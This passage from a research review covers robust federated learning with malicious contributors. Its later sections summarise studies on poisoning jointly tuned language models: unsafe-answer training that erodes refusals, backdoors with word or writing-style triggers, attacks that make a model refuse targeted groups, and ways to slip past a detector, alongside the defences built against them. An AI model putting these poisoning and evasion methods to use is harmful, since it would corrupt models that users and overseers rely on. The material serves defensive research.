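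In a smaller test, Konstantinov and Lampert used a book as the target and took reviews from ten other products. As they replaced books among the ten with unrelated products such as USB drives, training on the pooled reviews became less accurate, while the weighted method's accuracy approached that of training on the reference set alone.

In the second set of experiments, the researchers divided pictures of animals at random into a reference set and 59 sources of 500 pictures each, then corrupted some of the sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling labels or blurring pictures. They tested each kind of corruption on 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black, which made 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted sources. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the weighted method was clearly better than pooling in 468 comparisons and clearly better than the reference set alone in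 442. It was never clearly worse than either. The method can work even when most sources are corrupted because the reference set, unlike the other sources, is known to be good.

Neither experiment included both an unusual honest source and a malicious one. In the experiment on product reviews, the products differed from one another, but nobody had tampered with the reviews. In the experiment on pictures, some sources were corrupted, but the rest were random samples of one dataset.

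The server can use the method without seeing the contributors' data. If it shares the reference set, each contributor can compute its own discrepancy, although a malicious contributor could report a false value. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest using secure hardware to check the calculation.

### Accepting sources that resemble half of the others

A server without a reference set can compare the sources with one another. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, analysed a method that computes the discrepancy between every pair of sources. The method accepts each source that lies within a set distance of at least half of the others, then trains on all the accepted data without further weighting.

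The guarantee requires fewer than half of the sources to be corrupted, and all honest sources to draw their examples from one distribution. Honest sources are then close to one another, so the method accepts them all. A corrupted source that passes must be close to at least one honest source, which limits the harm it can do to the average loss. If k of the N sources are honest and each source has m examples, the excess error is at most of the order of

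1/√(k·m) + (1 − k/N) · 1/√m

With nine honest hospitals, one malicious one and 1,000 photographs each, this is about 0.011 + 0.003 = 0.014, compared with 0.032 for a hospital that trains alone. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, but they show why an honest hospital can gain from joining even when another member is malicious.

The gain depends on keeping the sources separate. Konstantinov's group proved that if the server merges their data first, no training method can reliably bring the error to zero, however many examples each source supplies. They also proved that if the corrupted share stays the same, each source must supply more examples, because adding sources alone is not enough.

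The method relies on honest sources having similar data, so it may reject the specialist hospital and accept a malicious one whose data is nearly typical. More data could make this worse. Two large samples from the same distribution should be nearly identical, so the method allows less distance between datasets as they grow, but real differences between hospitals don't shrink.

The same paper cites a 2018 proof by Qiao about sources with different inputs but the same labeling rule. When some sources are corrupted, it is still possible to learn a good model for each source, but not a single good model for all of them.

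### Mixing a contributor's own loss with the shared one

If each contributor has its own model, it can also choose its own degree of collaboration. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, let contributor i minimise

(1 − λ) · L_i + λ · L_H

where L_i is its own loss and L_H is the average loss of the honest contributors. This λ, the collaboration level, is unrelated to the λ in the previous method. At λ = 0 the contributor trains alone, and at λ = 1 it takes full part in joint training.

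Nobody knows who is honest, so the contributor has to estimate the gradient of L_H. It sends its current model to all the others, receives their gradients, combines them with a robust rule and mixes the result with its own gradient. Every contributor runs its own training process this way, which requires far more communication than training one joint model.

The simplest case is estimating an average. Each contributor has m measurements with variance σ² and wants to know its own true mean, μ_i. Minimising an upper bound on the error gives

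λ* = s / ((1 + κ)·s + ‖μ_i − μ_H‖² + κΔ²), with s = (1 − 1/(n − f)) · σ²/m

Here μ_H is the average of the honest contributors' means, Δ² is the average squared distance of those means from μ_H, and κ is the robustness coefficient of the aggregation rule. The best λ is lower when the contributor is unusual, when the honest contributors' means differ more, or when κ is large, as it must be when there are many attackers.

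Suppose eight ordinary hospitals have a true mean of 1 and a specialist has a mean of 5.5, so the honest average is 1.5 and Δ² is 2. Let s be 1. Without attackers, κ can be 0, and λ* is 0.80 for an ordinary hospital and 0.06 for the specialist. With one attacker among ten, κ is at least 1/8. At that value, an ordinary hospital's λ* drops to 0.62, while the specialist's stays at 0.06. The attacker has little effect on the specialist because it already had little reason to collaborate. Ten times as many measurements at every hospital would have a larger effect, lowering an ordinary hospital's λ* from 0.62 to 0.16.

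For classification, Allouah and colleagues assume that losses are smooth and strongly convex and that the honest gradients satisfy G-dissimilarity. After long training, a contributor's expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by at most

5Lλ²κG²/μ² + 2λΦ_i + 4β · √( [(1 − λ + λ/(n − f))² + λ²/(n − f)] / m )

with high probability. L and μ are the upper and lower limits on the curvature of the losses. The first term is the damage that attackers can do. In the second, Φ_i limits how far the contributor's expected loss can differ from the honest average for the same model. The last term is the error from having only m examples, and β grows with the complexity of the model. With nine honest contributors, full collaboration reduces the last term to about 35% of its value for a contributor training alone. It also brings in the first two terms in full.

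If constants and logarithms are left out, the λ that minimises the bound is roughly

(√(P/m) − Φ_i) / ((f/n) · G²)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1, where P measures the complexity of the model. Take P = 10, m = 1,000 and G² = 1, so that √(P/m) is 0.1. A contributor with Φ_i = 0.05 should choose λ = 0.5 if a tenth of the contributors are malicious and 0.25 if a fifth are. A contributor with Φ_i above 0.1 should train alone even if everybody is honest. So should the first contributor once it has 4,000 examples, because its own sampling error is then no larger than the error that other people's data would introduce. The omitted constants make these numbers illustrations of the direction of each effect and not recommended settings.

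The experiments had 20 contributors and used a trimmed mean after nearest-neighbour mixing, against attackers who reversed their updates. Each contributor's test data had the same class mix as its training data. On handwritten digits, when local data were scarce and three or six contributors were malicious, the highest accuracy came at a λ between 0 and 1. With nine malicious contributors, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy, and some contributors did better alone. These results use the λ that proved best in hindsight, whereas a hospital would have to choose λ using its own validation data. The attack was meant to lower accuracy, so the experiments do not show how λ affects a backdoor.

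### Choosing collaborators during training

A single λ treats all other contributors alike, although an ordinary hospital may have much to learn from seven of them and little from the eighth. Philippenko, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients*, let each contributor choose its collaborators again and again as training proceeds. Contributor i compares gradients at its own current model and computes

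r_ik = max(0, 1 − ‖g_k − g_i‖² / ‖g_i‖²)

where g_i is its own gradient and g_k is contributor k's. In one version, it collaborates equally with everyone whose r_ik exceeds a threshold, provided their gradients are equally noisy. In the other, the weight rises smoothly with r_ik. Contributors with less noisy gradients get more weight in both.

A contributor can choose to collaborate with another that does not choose it in return. If the specialist's gradient is 5.5 and an ordinary hospital's is 1.0 when training begins, the specialist gives the ordinary hospital a score of 0.33, but the ordinary hospital gives the specialist zero. As a contributor's model improves, its own gradient shrinks, so the same difference from another contributor lowers the score more, and the contributor collaborates with fewer others. Philippenko's group proved that the version with a threshold needs close to the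 smallest possible number of gradients to reach a given accuracy, under assumptions that include equal noise for all contributors.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Chosen collaborators (threshold) | Training alone | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial groups | 64.2 | 59.0 | 30.8 |
| Handwritten digits, artificial groups | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| Heart disease records | 82.3 | 82.1 | 75.2 |
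| IXI brain scans | 97.2 | 97.3 | 91.5 |

The method clearly outperformed training alone only on CIFAR-10, where the researchers had built groups of similar contributors into the data. On the two medical datasets, which have natural divisions, its main benefit was avoiding the harm that federated averaging caused.

Philippenko and colleagues say that choosing collaborators makes learning more robust to malicious ones, but their main experiments include no attack. Their rule for choosing collaborators would give a score of 0.998 to an attacker who sends a gradient of 0.95 to a hospital whose own gradient is 1.0. The rule limits crude attacks, since a gradient of −19 would score zero.

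### Whether robustness and learning conflict

Each of these methods gives unusual contributors less weight, at least from the point of view of typical contributors. Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that this drawback is unavoidable, because contributors collaborate to learn things they do not know and therefore cannot check.

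Raynal and Troncoso divide defences into two kinds. The first kind measures an update's distance from a reference point, such as the average update. A strict limit on this distance excludes informative honest updates, while a loose one lets an attacker move the model a little each round until it reaches the state the attacker wants. Raynal and Troncoso argue that anyone who could set the reference point and limit perfectly would know enough to construct good updates without help. The second kind tests how a model behaves on examples. They argue that judging updates accurately this way requires data that represent the whole task, and that anyone with such data could learn the task alone.

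In one experiment, ten contributors, two of them malicious, trained a model to predict diabetes. The error rate ended at 32% under all three distance-based defences tested, which matched the best result in the study whose set-up the experiment copied. But the final models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. The error rate looked normal only because most patients in the test data did not have the disease.

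In another experiment, Raynal and Troncoso measured how well a contributor could judge updates with its own data. They counted an update as harmful if it failed the defence's test on the full set of handwritten digits. A contributor with a random tenth of the training images wrongly accepted 32% of harmful updates under one defence and 37% under another. When a contributor had images of only two of the ten digits, about half of the updates it accepted were harmful. All contributors were honest, so a deliberate attacker would probably have got more harmful updates accepted.

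However, the proofs set a stricter standard than a useful defence has to meet. The first concerns a contributor who never makes a mistake. The second assumes that judging updates requires data that give the right answer for every possible model, but checking one finished model takes far fewer examples than training it. A few hundred photographs are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within a few percentage points, regardless of how many parameters it has. FLTrust is a practical counterexample, because its reference set was too small to train a good model but large enough to protect joint training.

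This reply doesn't help with kinds of data that the judge lacks altogether, which may be the kinds it most needs to learn about. Raynal and Troncoso accept that some uses, such as advertising, might tolerate the remaining risk, but they rule this out for health care.

### Which honest contributors lose their influence

Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, describe work by Touat and colleagues in which robust rules filtered out honest contributors with statistically rare data, particularly data from minority groups. *FedPCA* (2025) attributes this problem to many methods' reliance on loss, which is higher both for contributors with rare data and for those with wrong labels. Methods that aim for fairness give both groups more weight, and adding a robust method takes weight away from both.

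In some methods, each contributor multiplies its update by its own loss, so that the model improves most for those whose data it fits worst. A contributor with a loss of 2 sends an update four times as long as one with a loss of 0.5 and the same gradient. The server receives only the product, so it cannot distinguish a high loss from a malicious enlargement. H-nobs, a method of this kind, screens updates by length. In tests that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *FUSE*, it rejected between 22% and 36% of updates from the honest contributors with the highest losses, and up to 92% under its worst attack.

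Sun's group proposed an alternative, FUSE, in which the server uses 20 trusted examples of each class to compute the update that each class alone would produce. If contributors differ only in their class mix, every honest update is a combination of these class updates with no negative coefficients. The server finds the combination that best fits each update and rejects updates whose coefficients add up to far more than the median. It then rejects the updates whose best fit leaves the largest remainder.

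If two classes have updates (1, 0) and (0, 1), a specialist that sends (0.6, 0.8) has coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8 and no remainder. FLTrust would reduce the specialist's weight because its update differs in direction from the server's update of (1, 0). An attacker that sends (−1, 1) has coefficients of 0 and 1, and the remainder makes up half of its update's squared length.

FUSE rejected at most 9.7% of the high-loss honest updates. Each attacked round had ten honest contributors and four malicious ones, with moderate label skew (α = 1). The next table gives percentage accuracy under whichever of seven attacks lowered it most.

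| Dataset | FUSE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.9 | 43.8 (FLTrust) |
| Handwritten digits | 92.4 | 88.5 (FLTrust) |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 78.3 | 61.2 (FLTrust) |
| News articles | 77.8 | 64.4 (Krum) |

On CIFAR-10, the tenth of contributors with the lowest accuracy averaged 64% with FUSE and 31% with FLTrust. Protecting unusual contributors and resisting attacks therefore do not always conflict if the server knows how honest contributors are unusual, but that condition is hard to meet. The guarantees of Sun and colleagues assume that examples of each class look the same everywhere, so an update from a hospital with a different camera could leave a large remainder and be rejected. FUSE also rejects a fixed number of updates in every round. In these tests that number equalled the number of attackers, but a server that overestimated the number of attackers would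 reject honest updates too.

Another approach is to choose weights partly for fairness between groups. Wu, Curtis and Robinson's *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) studies training in which each contributor sends the server a processed dataset once. The server chooses weights that give a low loss on trusted examples, with a penalty for any link between a person's group and the model's predictions. In the tests, reliable contributors sent data processed to remove bias, and unreliable ones sent their original data.

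When three of five contributors were unreliable, a model trained with equal weights to predict who would pass a law exam favoured one racial group by 31 percentage points. The learned weights reduced this gap to 4 points, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.7%. An older method that gives more weight to contributors with typical losses had a gap of 49 points, because the unreliable contributors were the majority and their losses were therefore typical.

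In a simplified version of the test, the learned weights were 50% for each of the two reliable contributors and zero for the other three. The researchers measured accuracy and fairness only on the reliable contributors' test data, so their results do not show how well the model worked for people at the excluded institutions, who had not chosen what their institution sent. The method also needs trusted examples from every contributor, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge may not be available.

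Attackers can also target a group. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make a model less fair while keeping overall accuracy almost unchanged, so distance-based rules detect nothing unusual. Its defence weights contributors by a fairness score.

### Separate experts that can be removed

All the methods so far fix each contributor's influence during training. In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) postponed part of that decision until the model is in use. FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts language model, in which each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each piece of text.

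Every data owner starts from the same public model and trains one expert on its own data, next to a frozen copy of the public expert. Because all the new experts are trained to work with the same frozen one, they can work with each other. Each owner also trains a router embedding, a list of numbers that describes which text its expert should handle. To combine the experts, the developers put them side by side and stack their router embeddings, without further training on anyone's private data. Removing an owner's expert and router embedding removes that owner's contribution.

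Shi's group started with a public 7-billion-parameter model and added seven experts, for mathematics, code, news, creative writing, academic papers, educational text and Reddit posts. Most of these datasets were public stand-ins for private ones. The finished model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts at a time. The table compares it with the public model, each added expert alone, and Branch-Train-Merge (BTM), an older method that averages the predictions of separately trained models.

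| Model | Mathematics | Code | News writing | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 42.4 |
| Matching expert alone | 53.1 | 21.0 | 77.7 | 30.7 to 41.8 |
| BTM | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 52.4 |

Each expert alone had a lower average than the public model, so the private data became useful overall only when the experts were combined. The combined model lost some of the experts' skill in mathematics and code. In a smaller version with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much, which allowed it to use all of the data. Keeping the data separate therefore lowered the average by 3.7 points compared with the best pooled model.

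When Shi's group removed the news expert, the combined model got worse at news writing, but its performance on other tasks hardly changed. They also tested whether private text could leak by giving models the beginnings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. The combined model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 1.6% for the mathematics expert alone and 0.1% for a model not trained on them.

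Shi and colleagues did not test poisoning in their main experiments, and being able to remove an expert does not make the model safe. A malicious owner fully controls its expert and could train a backdoor into it. The owner also supplies the expert's router embedding, so it might be able to get text unrelated to the expert's subject routed there. Removal would work only after somebody had noticed the problem and found the expert responsible. A user who already had an input containing the trigger could switch off the experts one at a time until the bad output stopped. Without such an input, the poisoned expert could look useful, and removing it would lower the scores on its subject.

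## Experiments on language models tuned jointly

FlexOlmo keeps each owner's expert separate, but the more common way to train a language model jointly is to average adapters (small sets of added weights). An attacker may want the language model to give dangerous instructions or refuse harmless questions, rather than mislabel pictures as in the image experiments.

### Adapters and the text that shapes them

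Suppose the ten hospitals want a chatbot for patients. They all start from the same open model and tune it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed, uses W + BA in its place, and trains only the two thin matrices B and A, called the adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, B and A contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. The hospitals then use federated averaging on the adapters alone.

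In instruction tuning, each example pairs a request with a suitable response. In preference tuning, each example pairs a request with a better and a worse response. Such text has no fixed set of classes, but it varies between contributors in topic, language and tone. For example, a children's hospital explains things in simple words, and a hospital in Montreal answers partly in French. An addiction clinic answers frank questions about street drugs that a cautious chatbot would refuse, so its data look suspicious even though the clinic is honest, much like the melanoma specialist's data.

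Differences between contributors also cause an error that does not occur in ordinary averaging, because the server usually averages B and A separately instead of averaging their products. If B and A are single numbers, both 1 at one hospital and both 3 at another, the average of the two products is 5, but the product of the two averages is 4. The two results would be equal if the hospitals had identical adapters.

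### Unsafe answers that look ordinary to the server

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) showed that contributors can make a joint model unsafe by training on unsafe answers. They tuned Llama2-7B with ten contributors, three of them malicious, and drew three contributors at random for each of 100 rounds. The malicious contributors followed the training procedure, but their examples paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The honest contributors trained on real chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat.

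Six existing defences barely helped. Ye's group proposed repairing the finished model and leaving the updates alone. After the last round, the server tunes the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples that mix refusals of harmful requests with normal answers. These examples can come from an existing dataset, another language model or the joint model itself. In the table, "safe" is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a classifier labelled safe, and "helpful" is a score for answers to ordinary questions.

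| Training | LMSYS-Chat: safe | LMSYS-Chat: helpful | WildChat: safe | WildChat: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 | 4.19 | 43.3 | 4.75 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 26.0 | 4.14 | 12.3 | 4.54 |
| Attack, safest existing defence | 27.9 | 4.16 | 14.0 | 4.43 |
| Attack, then safety tuning: existing dataset | 44.2 | 4.11 | 17.5 | 4.85 |
| Attack, then safety tuning: another model's examples | 84.2 | 4.23 | 82.1 | 4.33 |
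| Attack, then safety tuning: the joint model's own examples | 72.9 | 3.73 | 57.7 | 4.39 |

The best repaired models were safer than the unattacked models. This comparison slightly favours the defence, because the unattacked models had no safety tuning of this kind. The base Llama2-7B model has none either, so the attack mostly kept the model from learning to refuse, rather than removing an existing tendency to refuse.

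*PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) tested four chat models that already had safety training. Tuning them for mathematics or medical questions changed less than 1% of their parameters, but a small group of malicious contributors still raised the success rate of harmful requests to as much as 80%. Safety tuning afterwards brought the rate below 10% but considerably reduced accuracy on the task. Ye's group used a helpfulness score that covers general conversation and might not reveal such a loss. If a server safety-tuned the hospitals' chatbot, the chatbot might also learn to refuse the questions that the addiction clinic had taught it to answer.

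Ye and colleagues say the older defences fail because harmful and ordinary examples both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, so their updates look alike. In one test, six honest contributors used three different datasets and four malicious ones used two. When the updates from the last round were compared for similarity, the malicious ones did not form a separate group. Krum gave no weight to two of the honest contributors.

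The attack succeeded even though all honest contributors in the main tests drew on the same collection, so it did not require unequal data. The sampling also put the older defences at a disadvantage. When a server draws three of ten contributors and three of the ten are malicious, attackers form a majority in 18% of rounds, and a defence that relies on the majority then favours them. Clearer evidence about unequal data comes from Li's group, which found that even advanced robust aggregation performed poorly when contributors' data differed strongly.

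### A trained detector for adapters

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about updates in *Safe-FedLLM*. Before joint training begins, the server trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on adapters of known origin. The probe uses the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer to estimate the probability that a contributor is malicious. The server then reduces that contributor's weight.

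The version that worked best has each contributor train a second, "shadow" adapter, which the server uses only for detection. If the probe flags a share ρ of the contributor's training steps, the contributor's usual weight is multiplied by

(1 − ρ)⁷

The factor is 0.21 when two of ten steps are flagged and 0.008 when five are. The table gives results for Llama3.1-8B with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data. The measures are the same as before, but a different model judged helpfulness, so the helpfulness scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

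| Malicious contributors | Plain averaging: safe | Plain averaging: helpful | Shadow version: safe | Shadow version: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 2.72 | – | – |
| 20% | 20.8 | 3.18 | 77.3 | 3.05 |
| 30% | 14.8 | 3.18 | 77.1 | 3.20 |
| 40% | 7.3 | 3.28 | 75.0 | 2.97 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 3.34 | 75.4 | 3.06 |

Under plain averaging, the model became less safe but scored higher for helpfulness as the number of attackers grew. Testing only helpfulness would therefore have favored the attacked models. The probe in the shadow version evaluates each contributor separately and does not rely on a majority, so it also worked when half of the contributors were malicious and attackers formed a majority in half of all rounds.

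On Qwen2.5-7B, with 30% of contributors malicious and the same two datasets, the shadow version reached 96.9% safe responses and a helpfulness score of 5.17. Two versions that inspect the ordinary adapters instead reached only 58.5% and 56.7% safe responses. The probe becomes less reliable in later rounds as the joint model changes, so these two versions stop updating their assessments after 20 rounds. The shadow adapter avoids this problem but doubles the memory needed for training.

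Tao's results do not necessarily contradict those of Ye and colleagues. A classifier trained on labelled examples can separate updates that look mixed when a server compares their overall directions. However, in each of Tao's tests, all the honest contributors drew on one conversation collection and all the malicious ones drew on one collection of harmful answers. The probe was trained on other examples from the same collections, so it may have learned partly to recognise the collections, as the X-ray models learned to recognise hospitals.

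If the probe misclassified the addiction clinic's frank answers as harmful in just two of ten steps, the clinic would lose about four-fifths of its weight. Contributors also train their own shadow adapters, so a Byzantine contributor could presumably train the shadow adapter on harmless text and the real one on harmful text. Tao and colleagues list further practical limits, including that each base model needs a new probe and that the probe's training and the contributors' training must start from the same random values.

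### Contributors who teach the model to refuse

A model can also do harm by refusing to answer. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) studies contributors who train a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group but answer everything else. The experiments used Llama2-7B and targeted lawyers, gamers, men and the US Democratic Party.

The model refused the targeted questions more often as the share of malicious contributors rose from 1% to 20%. At 10%, it refused 58.75% of these questions on average if the attackers controlled only their data, and 66.25% if they also altered their training objective. It refused fewer than 10% of questions on other topics. With two of ten contributors malicious and the Democratic Party as the target, these rates were 95% and 98%. Four defences, including MultiKrum, lowered them only to between 91% and 97%,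 while safety and helpfulness scores changed little.

The paper's explanation is that a model with safety training needs only a small change to refuse something new. Suppose a certain kind of response has probability p and the attacker wants to raise it to a. The smallest possible change in the model's output distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

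Raising the probability of a refusal from 1% to 90% requires a change of 3.8, while raising that of a completely new answer from one in a million to 90% requires at least 12.1. In the experiments, the attackers' updates were closer to the previous joint model than the honest ones were, so a defence that rejects outliers would be more likely to exclude an honest contributor than an attacker.

This attack does not depend on unequal data, because the honest contributors had similar mixes of instructions, but real differences between contributors' data could make the attack harder to recognise. A hospital may have good reasons to teach a chatbot not to give dosage advice, and its updates could resemble an attacker's. To tell the two apart, somebody has to decide which questions the model should answer.

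### Harmful text in honest contributors' data

Contributors may also hold harmful examples without knowing it. A hospital that trains on patients' messages, for instance, also trains on whatever a malicious user has typed. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied backdoors planted this way with ten contributors who all followed the training procedure. When a tenth of all training examples carried the backdoor, it worked on 93% to 99.5% of questions containing the trigger. An ordinary adverb was about as effective a trigger as a meaningless string of letters.

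Spreading the poisoned examples evenly across contributors made the attack harder to stop. When 2% of every contributor's examples were poisoned, attack success exceeded 70%. Krum and FreqFed, a defence based on patterns in the frequencies of an update, kept attack success near zero while fewer than half of the contributors held poisoned examples. Both defences failed once most contributors held them, because a typical update then contained the backdoor.

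To track the backdoor during training, the researchers split each joint update into a part along the backdoor's direction and a part at right angles to it, then divided the squared length of the first part by the squared length of the second. Lengths of 3 and 4, for example, give a ratio of 9/16. The ratio rose early in training and then fell, because a backdoor that the model has already learned produces little further change. A server that checked only late updates might therefore miss the backdoor. In practice, a server could not calculate this ratio, because estimating the backdoor's direction requires knowing which contributors hold poisoned examples.

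These contributors had similar data, so the main finding does not depend on differences between their data, though it does depend on how the poison is distributed. A robust rule can reject a single contributor if all the poison comes from them, but it cannot isolate the poison this way if every contributor has a little.

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moves the inspection to the contributor's own device, where the text is readable. It uses a classifier with 25 million parameters, trained to imitate Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion. The small classifier checks every request before training. If it flags one, the device marks a standard refusal as the preferred response and the original answer as the rejected one.

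Exchanging the two responses reverses what the model learns. For a request x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the training loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π gives the probabilities of the model in training, π₀ those of the starting model, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely and y⁻ less likely. If y⁺ is a harmful answer, training therefore makes it more likely.

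Zhu's group tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ten contributors on about 16,000 requests, 40% of them harmful. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Before tuning | Tuned on unfiltered text | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests that succeeded | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Role-play attacks that succeeded | 83.6 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded | 67.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
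| Safe requests answered in full | 92.8 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 46.9 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.7 | 53.5 | 55.4 |

The defence removed most of the damage on plain harmful requests without making the model refuse safe requests more often. Replacing harmful answers with refusals mattered, since 25.6% of plain harmful requests succeeded when the devices only deleted the flagged examples. The model was still easy to mislead with role-play, as it had been before tuning.

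FedDetox was less successful at restoring truthfulness. Tuning on harmless text alone gave a TruthfulQA score of 45.8%, so the defence recovered only 5 of the 12 points lost, possibly because the classifier checks only the request and would miss a false or harmful answer to an innocent question.

Zhu and colleagues did not vary how much contributors' data differed. The check doesn't compare contributors, so it would work the same way if all their data were alike. But its mistakes would harm some contributors' data more than others'. A classifier that flagged questions about street drugs, for example, would turn much of the addiction clinic's useful data into refusals. A malicious contributor could switch the check off, so FedDetox protects against careless contributors more than dishonest ones.

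### Unequal text lengths

Few of these experiments varied how unequal the data was step by step to measure the effect. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did so for backdoors, using Llama2-7B-Chat and ten contributors, four of them malicious. The researchers sorted the training text into five groups by length and divided the groups among contributors using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. With a small α, some contributors have mostly short texts and others mostly long ones, so the results provide little information about differences in topic or tone. In the main test of α, a trigger made the model respond with insults.

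The defence links two contributors if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each contributor by its number of links, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else. Contributors that do not fit a group containing more than half of the federation get no weight. Like FoolsGold, the defence relies on the assumption that attackers with a shared goal send unusually similar updates.

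The next table gives averages over five attacks, in per cent.

| Division of text lengths | Attack success, plain averaging | Attackers that FedGraph detected | Honest contributors that FedGraph rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 55.85 | 85.25 | 5.00 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.82 | 93.55 | 2.83 |
| α = 10 | 67.72 | 98.25 | 1.00 |
| α = 100 | 72.92 | 98.25 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 66.15 | 91.75 | 3.00 |

Attacks succeeded least often where the data were most unequal (α = 0.1). The paper's text reports a 61.82% success rate for α = 0.1 and concludes that unequal data make attacks much more effective, but its table gives that figure for α = 0.5, and the results for the individual attacks confirm the table. Most of the difference between α = 0.1 and an equal division came from a single attack that uses several alternative triggers. It succeeded 6% of the time at α = 0.1 and 50% with the equal division,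 while the other four attacks averaged 68% and 70%, respectively. As in the image experiments, the effect of unequal data seems to depend on the attack.

FedGraph detected 85.25% of attackers at α = 0.1, compared with 91.75% with equal data, and rejected 5% of honest contributors instead of 3%. The 6.5-point drop in detection is hard to interpret because detection was also 6.5 points higher at α = 100 than with equal data, although those two divisions are almost the same. Much of the weakness at α = 0.1 again came from one attack, for which FedGraph found 56% of the attackers and rejected 15% of the honest contributors. With FedGraph in place, average attack success stayed below 3% at every α.

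In a separate test at α = 0.9, FedGraph detected 95.5% of attackers, while FLAME and FreqFed detected fewer than a quarter and rejected about half of the honest contributors. Even with FedGraph, the jointly tuned models were of doubtful use. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 353, roughly as if the model were guessing among 353 equally likely words each time. Chen and colleagues also assumed an honest majority. With four attackers among ten contributors, all six honest ones must fit into the same group, so the method does not allow for a hospital with unusual text.

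### Writing style and language

A writing style can serve as a trigger, without any odd word for a filter to find. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, rewrote questions in the style of the Bible and paired them with a misleading answer. They divided the data equally among 25 honest contributors, and a tenth of the contributors' examples were poisoned. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 92% to 99.9% of questions in that style across four datasets.

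In the *ProtegoFed* defence, each contributor computes a gradient for every example, converts it into frequencies and clusters the results. It sends the centre of its largest cluster to the server. The server clusters these centres, averages those in the largest cluster and sends the average back as a guide to what clean examples look like. Each contributor then keeps only the examples that cluster with this guide. In the tests with equal data, the method found every example in the biblical style and reduced attack success to zero. It wrongly flagged few clean examples.

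A contributor whose honest text differs from everyone else's might fare worse, because the guide comes from the largest group. If nine hospitals write in English and one in French, the French hospital's examples could fall outside its clean cluster. That hospital might also give the model an accidental trigger if its French answers contained a harmful pattern that the English ones lacked. Neither the *FedGraph* experiment, which varied text length, nor the *ProtegoFed* tests with equal data can settle these questions. A direct test would give honest contributors text in different languages or tones and hide the poison in only one language or tone.

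## Audits of how attacks and defences have been tested

Most of the experiments so far used between ten and a few hundred contributors, and attackers often controlled at least a tenth of them. Several groups have asked whether such tests resemble real systems and whether comparisons between them are fair.

### How many contributors an attacker could control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared research on attacks that lower overall accuracy with federated learning systems already in use, such as those for Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit-risk predictions. Papers on attacks assumed that up to 25% of contributors were malicious, and papers on defences up to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean about 250 million phones.

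Shejwalkar and colleagues considered shares of up to 0.1% realistic for attackers who corrupt only data, and up to 0.01% for attackers who control updates, who must break into each phone and remain undetected. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from observed attacks, and they depend on the company being able to block fake accounts. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 each, before running costs.

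In the paper's largest experiment, 34,000 contributors held handwritten characters and 50 took part in each round. Plain averaging still produced a fairly accurate model at realistic shares of malicious contributors. According to the introduction, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of contributors corrupted their data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% sent false updates. The results section instead gives losses of about 5 and 2 points.

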